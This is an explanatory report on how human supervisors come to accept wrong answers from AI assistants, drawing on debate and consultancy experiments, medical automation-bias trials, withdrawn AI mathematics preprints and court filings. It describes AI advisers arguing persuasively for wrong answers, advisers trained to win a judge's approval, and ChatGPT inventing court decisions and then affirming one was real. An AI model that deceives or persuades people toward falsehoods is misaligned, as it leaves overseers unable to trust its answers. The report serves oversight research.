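Even when GPT-4's answer was wrong, reading it raised people's confidence in it, and doing research to test it raised their confidence further. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants' notes support this explanation. Several wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One explained, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

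Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and a person starts out 75% confident. A search that finds nothing should then raise their confidence to 80%, and one that finds a contradiction should lower it to 33%. This person will become more confident in most wrong answers, because most searches find nothing. But their average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, from 75% to 66%:

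70% × 80% + 30% × 33% = 66%

If people interpret the results correctly, any search should lower their average confidence in wrong answers, because contradictions turn up more often for wrong answers and finding one lowers confidence sharply. It is therefore a bad sign that average confidence in wrong answers rose.

The rise has two other possible explanations. Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little after first reading its answer, in which case part of the rise would be a justified correction. Or the web pages on those 12 questions may have been misleading, perhaps in the same way as the text GPT-4 learned from. Having another large group research the same questions without seeing an AI answer would separate this second explanation from confirmation bias. If that group became equally confident in the wrong options, the sources would be the cause.

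The bias may also affect supervisors who have not yet seen an answer. If they can guess what a generally reliable model would claim, their guess could influence how they weigh the evidence. Recchia and colleagues call this an *implicit consultancy effect* and suggest testing for it by showing judges the model's answer before any other method of supervision begins.

### An adviser with an assigned side

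In *consultancy*, a single expert argues for an answer, and a less informed judge can ask questions before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Researchers run two versions of consultancy, and a false acceptance rate means something different in each.

In *assigned consultancy*, the experimenters choose which answer the adviser defends, and half the time they choose the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to imitate the worst case of training on human approval, where a model learns to argue convincingly whether or not it is right. In *open consultancy*, which Recchia and colleagues used in their main experiment, the adviser argues for the answer it considers correct.

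Assigned consultancy produces many wrong answers to study. With 48 questions, 24 of the adviser's answers would be wrong, compared with 12 in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, and even fewer with a more accurate model. Experimenters can also have an adviser defend both answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the comparison between right and wrong answers.

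In assigned consultancy the errors are planted, so a judge who knows how the experiment works has no reason to trust the adviser, and always deferring to it would score 50%. In open consultancy the adviser's errors are its own, and deferring works most of the time, as it does for users of a good model. Open consultancy therefore gives a better estimate of how many ordinary mistakes a supervisor will accept. Assigned consultancy is closer to an adviser deliberately defending a falsehood, provided the adviser is good at it.

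That condition made a large difference in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The advisers were either GPT-4 or people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They had read a short story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the adviser's arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. When defending the wrong answer, human advisers persuaded the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

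Judges also accepted only 74% of GPT-4's right answers, compared with roughly 88% of the human advisers' (calculated from the overall accuracy). So part of the gap comes from judges being stricter with GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, perhaps because its training had favored honesty, and that catching it in a clumsy lie gave the judge a strong clue. Only about 48 human sessions and 38 GPT-4 sessions had an adviser arguing for a wrong answer, so the rates at which judges accepted wrong answers have standard errors of roughly 7 and 5 points.

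The 13% for GPT-4 is far below the 63% for GPT-3.5's natural errors in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to use a model's performance on an assigned falsehood to predict how convincing its natural errors are.

### Adding an opponent

In a *debate*, a second expert argues for the other answer. Michael and colleagues tested this with the same kinds of experts and questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test in which models did all the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

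| Experts | Accuracy with one assigned adviser | False acceptance with one assigned adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 40% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 13% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 78% | 22% to 44% | 88% |

The range in the last row follows from the 78%, which is a balanced accuracy. Judges accepted at most 44% of the wrong answers, which would be the rate if they had accepted every right one. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse when the adviser was wrong, so judges accepted more than 22% of the wrong answers.

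Every mistaken verdict in a debate means that the wrong answer won, so the share of errors accepted is 100% minus the accuracy. With human experts, this share fell from 40% with a single adviser to 16% in a debate. With GPT-4-Turbo, it fell from somewhere above 22% to 12%. With GPT-4, it rose from 13% to 22%, although the difference in accuracy was within the noise.

An opponent helps mainly because it can bring up evidence the other side leaves out. In Khan and colleagues' study, 74% of the mistaken verdicts on a single adviser were cases where the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser that was wrong. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that didn't. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

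When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for model judges, the judges' accuracy rose in debates but fell with a single adviser.

These experiments gave the experts more information than the judge but not necessarily more skill, and the verified quotations gave the judge reliable evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a debater could invent a different story. They also tested a gap in ability by having GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions in front of the weaker Claude 2. Claude 2 was no more accurate with the debates than alone. The models are now old, but this result is closer to the case of a non-expert judging answers to a surgical question than the results with stories are.

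In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weak models as judges, debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but its advantage over open consultancy was less clear. In the paper's *open debate*, the assistant picks the answer it believes and another model argues against it. Judges followed the assistant less often than in open consultancy. They did better when it was wrong but somewhat worse when it was right, and according to Recchia and colleagues, there was no consistent advantage overall. Much of the difference could come from judges being less willing to accept the assistant's answers in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

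The preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 included a similar test with people. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, and not evidently less accurate on those it had got right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but this difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had also not planned the separate analysis of wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

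The version of open consultancy in these studies is also easy to beat. When Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024, he had in mind an adviser trained on the judge's verdicts to be as convincing as possible. Neither Kenton, Siegel and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained their advisers this way. Training against a judge can sharply raise the acceptance of wrong answers, so these results probably understate how convincing a trained adviser would be.

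Debates about unfamiliar stories also avoid the problem of prior beliefs. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges began within five points of 50% in 91% of the debates. In contrast, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) held either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong verdict, confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate. Skeptical judges changed their beliefs in similar ways under both formats, so hearing an opposing argument may be less helpful to people who already distrust the accepted answer.

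## Experiments on people who receive wrong advice

People often have an answer in mind before they see the assistant's, and sometimes it is the same wrong answer. If an experiment records only their final answer, researchers can't tell whether the assistant misled them or agreed with them. Psychologists who study advice separate the two cases with the *judge-advisor procedure*, in which a person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again.

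### Mistakes people had already made

Take an invented set of 100 two-choice questions. The assistant gets 60 right, and so does the person when working alone.

| | Assistant wrong (40 questions) | Assistant right (60 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer matched the advice | 24 | 44 |
| Person's first answer differed | 16 | 16 |
| Person switched to the advice | 4 | 8 |
| Final answers that matched the advice | 28 (70%) | 52 (87%) |
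| Switches as a share of disagreements | 25% | 50% |

The person ends up with the assistant's wrong answer on 28 of 40 questions, a false acceptance rate of 70%. But they had already made 24 of those mistakes before they saw any advice. The assistant had only 16 right answers to talk them out of, and it succeeded with four. The last row of the table is the *switching rate*. If people never abandon an answer that the adviser agrees with, the two figures are related by

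false acceptance rate = prior agreement + (1 − prior agreement) × switching rate

which here is 60% + 40% × 25%, or 70%. A wrong answer does the same damage whoever thought of it first, so the 70% matters to someone who wants to know how many errors get through. To find out how persuasive the wrong advice was, we need the 25%.

Researchers use several versions of these counts to measure *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Schemmer and colleagues measure the share of wrong first answers that people replace with right advice (50% in the example) and the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong (75%). Schoeffer and colleagues instead use the usual four counts of right and wrong answers accepted and rejected.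 This method doesn't require people to answer before seeing the advice, but it can't distinguish those whom the advice persuaded from those who already agreed with it.

Guo and colleagues proposed calculating acceptance only where a person's first answer differed from the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

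Those two rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to take advice. They still ended up with the wrong answer on roughly half of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases. This includes 13% in which people's first answers differed from the AI's and 10%, more than two fifths of the AI's errors, in which people had already made the same mistake on their own.

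(For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had no first answers from the people who saw the advice. They estimated switching by comparing these people with a separate group who worked alone, which is less exact.)

Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. If the first person's answer differs from the AI's, a second person answers independently, and that answer is final. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But the second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The d′ is 0.48, hardly better than with advice, while c falls to −0.31. Most of the gain therefore came from agreeing with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. On the cases the AI got wrong, the procedure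 was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice.

### Conversations with a right or wrong track record

Most of the advice in those datasets was a label or a probability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss their answers with a language model. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a copy of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half of the questions right.

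Each person then had five conversations with the model, each about one of the questions and lasting up to five minutes. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it agreed with the person's answer twice and disagreed twice. It defended the right answer in all four for some people, in two for others, and in none for the rest. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the person's first answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched.

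In some conditions, people also learned the right answer after each conversation. One experiment replaced the conversation with a hint that contained only the assistant's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
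| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (386 people), language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment bears most directly on false acceptance. Its last question was always the one the person had answered correctly and most confidently, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on it. All the percentages from that experiment are rates of accepting a wrong answer, and the column headings describe only the assistant's earlier record.

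Without feedback, the assistant's earlier record made no clear difference. An assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had been right four times persuaded them 38% of the time. With about 100 people in the two groups together, a difference of that size could easily be chance. With feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people only 21% of the time, while the one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Feedback on a good assistant made people more likely to accept its first error.

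The rates in the first two experiments are so high partly because the last question was the one the person had been least sure about. Someone who is close to guessing may switch without being persuaded at all. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

(1 − confidence in the first answer) ÷ 2

with confidence running from 0 to 1. On average it was 40% in the first experiment, so the 61% for the assistant that had always been wrong is about 20 points above chance. In the third experiment, where people were very confident, chance switching was below 3%.

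Feedback made people warier of a bad assistant but showed little sign of helping them judge a particular answer. In the first experiment, where the last piece of advice was right for about half the participants, people accepted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who received no feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the assistant's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones when it disagreed with them. Yet those who had resisted several wrong answers were just as willing to believe the assistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

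Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, when the adviser disagreed with someone in their first conversation, language models persuaded the person 83% of the time, compared with 50% for other participants acting as advisers. The overall figures were 83% for language models and 65% for people, but these include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, which makes the human advisers look more persuasive than they were.

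### The advantage of arguing for the truth

If wrong answers were much harder to defend than right ones, people could catch errors by asking questions. Jones and colleagues looked for this difference in 677 conversations in which a language model disagreed with the person and its earlier record could not have revealed the answer. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.32.

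The advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. At 50% confidence, there was almost none. At 90% confidence, the fitted model predicts that people would accept 77% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.49. Most of the difference came from people whose first answer was right, because they became less likely to change it as their confidence rose. Confidence had less effect on people whose first answer was wrong.

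Hints gave the truth no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the discussion and not from how plausible the answers look. Some of it may have come from models abandoning their assigned position, which they did in 8% of the conversations in which it was wrong but in only one of 1,467 in which it was right. On one question, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, the model conceded more than half the time when told to defend the wrong answer. Excluding conversations in which the model conceded reduced the overall advantage to just below statistical significance, although its link with confidence remained.

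Advisers may also be more convincing when they are honestly mistaken than when they are told to defend an answer they think is wrong. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people of a wrong answer 43% of the time when the advisers had originally given that answer themselves, and 26% of the time when they had originally given the right one.

Jones and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting wrong advice in it. People whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one university, and nobody earned a bonus for being right, so people with more at stake might do better.

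### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A supervisor who cannot tell whether an answer is right may be able to withhold judgement and pass the answer on to someone else. Wrong advice might make supervisors less willing to do this, but a two-choice task cannot show that effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether people still withhold judgement when an AI offers an answer.

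Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions, and they used a language model that got nearly all the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment that used wrong answers written in advance, the corresponding rates were 44% and 3%.

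In the second experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The advice was almost always wrong, so the drop in "I don't know" answers can't have been a sensible decision to rely on a good source, although participants couldn't have known in advance that the advice was bad.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with AI access declined only 2% of the questions under these terms, although just 17% of their answers were correct. People without AI also declined less often than the payments justified. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every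 question, and the share of questions declined with AI access rose from 2% to 8%. Without AI, the share was 41% under the same payments.

People who stood to lose money asked for advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. In the fourth of these studies, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined still fell from 35% to 1% without payments and from 39% to 7% with them.

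Marcoccia and colleagues did not collect people's answers before giving them advice in these comparisons. Random assignment partly makes up for this, since the groups should have had similar knowledge of the films. The comparisons show the average effect of AI access, but not which people would have declined without it.

### Doctors given deliberate errors

Medical researchers who study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, often plant errors in that advice. One trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors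 into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations were altered in some cases scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, its accuracy on the altered ones was about 62%. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

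Doctors did not necessarily accept the remaining 38% of the errors, since they could have reached a wrong diagnosis for other reasons. The comparison group had correct advice, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors. Adding a group without AI, or asking doctors for a first diagnosis before each recommendation, would separate the two effects.

The same difficulty applies to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiologists in training. The trainees chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell significantly among less experienced trainees but stayed about the same among advanced ones.

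The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an older mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. The 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the researchers began mixing in errors, which made up 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a run of correct early answers can itself make people more willing to accept later errors, at least when they know the early answers were correct.

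### More information about the advice

Showing people more of an AI's reasoning might help them spot its errors. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, some saw explanations, and some saw both. Each person judged 16 cars, and the overall verdict was right for 12 of them.

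| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

Accuracy rose by 5 points, mostly because people followed the AI more often. The change in d′ is about half its standard error (roughly 0.13 if we treat each decision as independent), while the change in c is almost four times its standard error. Following every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, which is higher than people achieved in any condition.

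Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the 56.2% and 64.6% include people who would have made the same mistake without it. The increase between the two figures is easier to interpret because Mishra and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so the share of such people should have been about the same in each.

Showing people the separate verdicts made them follow the overall verdict more often when the separate verdicts agreed, but made little difference when they conflicted. When they agreed, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8% without the separate verdicts, and wrong advice 75.0% of the time, up from 62.5%. Agreement didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both separate verdicts also came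 from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

Benk and Miller's results with explanations were in the same direction. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, explanations alone raised accuracy slightly. The explanations clearly increased how often people followed right advice, but the researchers detected no effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

People can also become more likely to accept an assistant's answer when it asks them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement in the instructions. When the assistant had first asked about their preferences, people felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, errors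 included. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the question had not been about the error itself.

Anyone who compared the answer with the instructions could see these errors. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues had also tried factual errors that people could detect only by opening the linked sources. Of 21 participants, six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error.

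### Applying the results to a stronger assistant

The rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how many errors a supervisor would accept from a much stronger assistant. The advice was often scripted, and it was wrong far more often than a good assistant's would be. Half the recommendations in the doctors' altered set contained errors, and nearly all the answers about films were wrong. The advisers also varied in ability. Those in Berger and colleagues' datasets were more accurate than people on average, but some of Jones and colleagues' human advisers knew no more than the people they were advising.

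The third experiment by Jones and colleagues is especially unlike scalable oversight, because its participants started out confident and right. A supervisor facing an answer beyond their own ability would more often resemble the unsure participants in the second experiment, who switched about 89% of the time and resisted wrong answers no more often than right ones. Those participants could at least understand the two options they were choosing between, while a supervisor might not understand the long technical answer they are checking.

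Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more likely than the acceptance rates to carry over to weak supervisors of a stronger assistant. When Mishra and colleagues gave participants more information about the advice, the participants mainly became more lenient. A developer who adds explanations to a stronger assistant's answers may see the same effect.

A supervisor who is weaker than the assistant would get reliable feedback on its answers mainly for easier tasks, where the assistant is nearly always right. If people respond as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiment, this good record will make them more likely to accept the assistant's errors on harder tasks. That experiment covered only four earlier answers in one sitting, so the effect after months of use could be larger or smaller.

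The judge-advisor procedure is also harder to use on open-ended tasks. A person who disagrees with wrong advice must be right if there are only two choices, but on an open-ended question they may have a different wrong answer, and switching then replaces one mistake with another. Someone reviewing a program or a long report may have no first answer to compare with their final one. Asking for a first answer could also change the result, as it did for Zhou's model judge, which accepted far fewer errors once it had to commit to its own answer. A study could test this in people by asking a random half for a first answer and comparing how many of the assistant's errors each half accepts.

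## Errors found after acceptance in real use

Outside experiments there is usually no answer key, but someone may still find a mistake later by applying a stronger check than the supervisor did. Records of these discoveries involve natural errors, real assistants and supervisors with something to lose. They omit accepted errors that nobody has found yet, so the count of discovered errors is a lower bound on the number accepted, provided the later checks are correct.

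### Withdrawn mathematics papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they describe as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

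If posting a manuscript counts as accepting it, the three withdrawals are 0.4% of the accepted answers. But all three stem from one mistake, so they count as one discovery, and a day is very little time for anyone to read 722 papers.

The 0.4% also isn't a false acceptance rate, which depends on how many flawed drafts OpenAI rejected before posting. Suppose the three withdrawn manuscripts were the only wrong ones it posted. Its false acceptance rate would be 3% if it had rejected 97 flawed drafts and 50% if it had rejected only three, but the public release would look the same either way.

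About 45% of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The figure comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any Lean code, but that is weak evidence that the code prevents errors. More than half of the manuscripts had none, so a single error occurring at random would probably have been in one of those anyway.

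The better reason to trust a checked proof is that, apart from bugs in Lean itself, if the code compiles with no placeholders or extra assumptions, the theorem it states is true. Code can also compile when its author has left a gap in the proof with a placeholder or declared an extra assumption, so someone has to rule out both. The supervisor no longer has to follow the proof, but does have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove.

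Xena gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This error would soon be found, since nobody could prove the false version. A supervisor is more likely to miss a misstatement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem, because its proof compiles.

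Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a substantial result but not the whole conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the gap doesn't mean that any of these papers is wrong. But a supervisor who accepted all 290 results because they came with Lean code would have accepted about 38 main theorems that Lean had not checked.

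Comparing the two statements can be a lot of work. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification). The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false.

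Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers had still not gone through all the necessary tests, although the author had no reason to expect any to fail.

### Software changes that developers undo

Software companies keep a more regular record. A developer proposes a code change in a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it and decides whether to merge it. If the change later causes trouble, someone can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code. The share of merged changes that developers later revert is easy to calculate, but it may not accurately measure how many errors the reviewers accepted.

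He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is some evidence that the extra code did not contain more errors of the conspicuous kind that lead to a revert. It is much weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the revert rate depends on two things besides how many errors reviewers let through:

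revert rate = share of merged changes with an error × chance that someone finds the error and reverts the change + share reverted for other reasons

If developers have twice as much code to look after, they may become less likely to find each error. In this invented example, the share of merged changes with an error doubles and the chance of finding and reverting each one halves:

| | Before | After |
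|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an error | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Errors found and reverted | 20 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors not reverted | 30 | 160 |

The revert rate stays at 2% while the number of errors left in the code rises more than fivefold.

Developers who find an error often fix it with a second change instead of reverting the first. This is especially likely with subtle errors, which may go unnoticed until other code depends on the faulty change and reverting it would break that code. Some reverts also happen for reasons other than errors, such as when a company revises its product plans. So the revert rate is not even a strict lower bound on the share of faulty changes.

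A company could measure accepted errors more accurately by tracing each later bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. This would count the errors developers fixed but miss the ones they never noticed. To find those, someone has to re-examine merged changes that have caused no trouble, ideally a random sample.

### Invented cases in a court filing

Courts sometimes document accepted errors in detail. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury lawsuit against an airline, a federal judge in New York found that a lawyer's 2023 filing relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. The judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

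The six fabrications are certain, but they can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings that year contained AI-written citations or how many invented cases other lawyers caught before filing. Invented cases are also among the easiest errors to discover later, since the opposing side has good reason to look up a citation and can check in a legal database whether the case exists. A real decision cited for a point it doesn't quite support is harder to detect. The other side has to read and understand the decision, and even then the two sides may disagree about what it means. Counts of invented cases are therefore a poor measure of how often lawyers accept subtler mistakes.

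### How evaluators came to pass flawed answers

These records rarely explain why someone accepted an error. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons by having three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then reviewed the evaluators' comments.

The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the Olympic Games, and evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, relevance and depth. The second had seven everyday problems, and evaluators used a simpler form that also covered satisfaction. The third had six questions designed to mislead the chatbots, some of them about things that do not exist, and evaluators only had to report errors in the answers.

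The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. One question in the first round was about planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms, with mid-May as the only possible time to travel. The chatbot Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by that time. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind. They also mixed up the criteria, for instance by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth. In the second round, one evaluator gave DeepSeek's plan for a train journey the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score and the third gave it the highest.

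Evaluators missed problems even when their only task was to find them. When asked about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly answered that no such charter existed, but then listed changes anyway, based on other documents. None of the three evaluators reported this. Oliveira and colleagues count it as speculation that the evaluators accepted. The example is debatable, because the answer did contain the correction a careful reader needed.

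All three evaluators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. With only three people, the study can help explain why errors get through but can't be used to estimate how often they do. Oliveira and colleagues also report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The questions and the forms both changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell whether the density of the answers, fatigue or the new form was responsible.

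The analysts judged each answer before they saw the evaluators' comments, to keep hindsight from influencing them. This precaution is useful for any later check.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people independently check the same accepted answers, we can estimate how many errors both missed from the overlap between the errors they find. This method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

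Suppose reviewer A finds 12 wrong answers in a set that a supervisor has accepted. Reviewer B finds 10, of which 6 are also on A's list. A therefore found 6 of B's 10 errors, or 60%. If A was just as likely to find the errors that B missed, then A found about 60% of all the errors, and the total is

estimated errors = A's count × B's count ÷ number both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain.

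With counts this small, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had both found five of the same errors instead of six, it would have been 24, and with seven, about 17. The reviewers also have to confirm that every reported error is real, because a false alarm will usually be on only one list, which makes the overlap look smaller and the estimate too high.

The bigger problem is that both reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose the set contains another 20 errors that are too subtle for either of them to find. Their counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, so the estimate would still be 20, although the true number is 40.

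The estimate can be far too low even if every error has some chance of being found and the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 obvious errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors and they have 13 in common, so together they find 23. The formula gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25, which implies that about two errors remain when there are 17. Most of the errors that one reviewer finds are obvious ones, which the other is likely to find too, so the large overlap makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

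For subtle errors, then, the result is best read as a lower bound, though a higher one than the plain count. It can also be too high if one reviewer looks mainly at calculations and the other mainly at citations, because they will then find few of the same errors. Two model judges would make a poor pair of reviewers, since models tend to share mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did. It is better to combine checks that fail in different ways. In mathematics, one reviewer could read the proofs while another tries to formalize them in Lean, where a missing step is an obstacle even if the written proof looks plausible.

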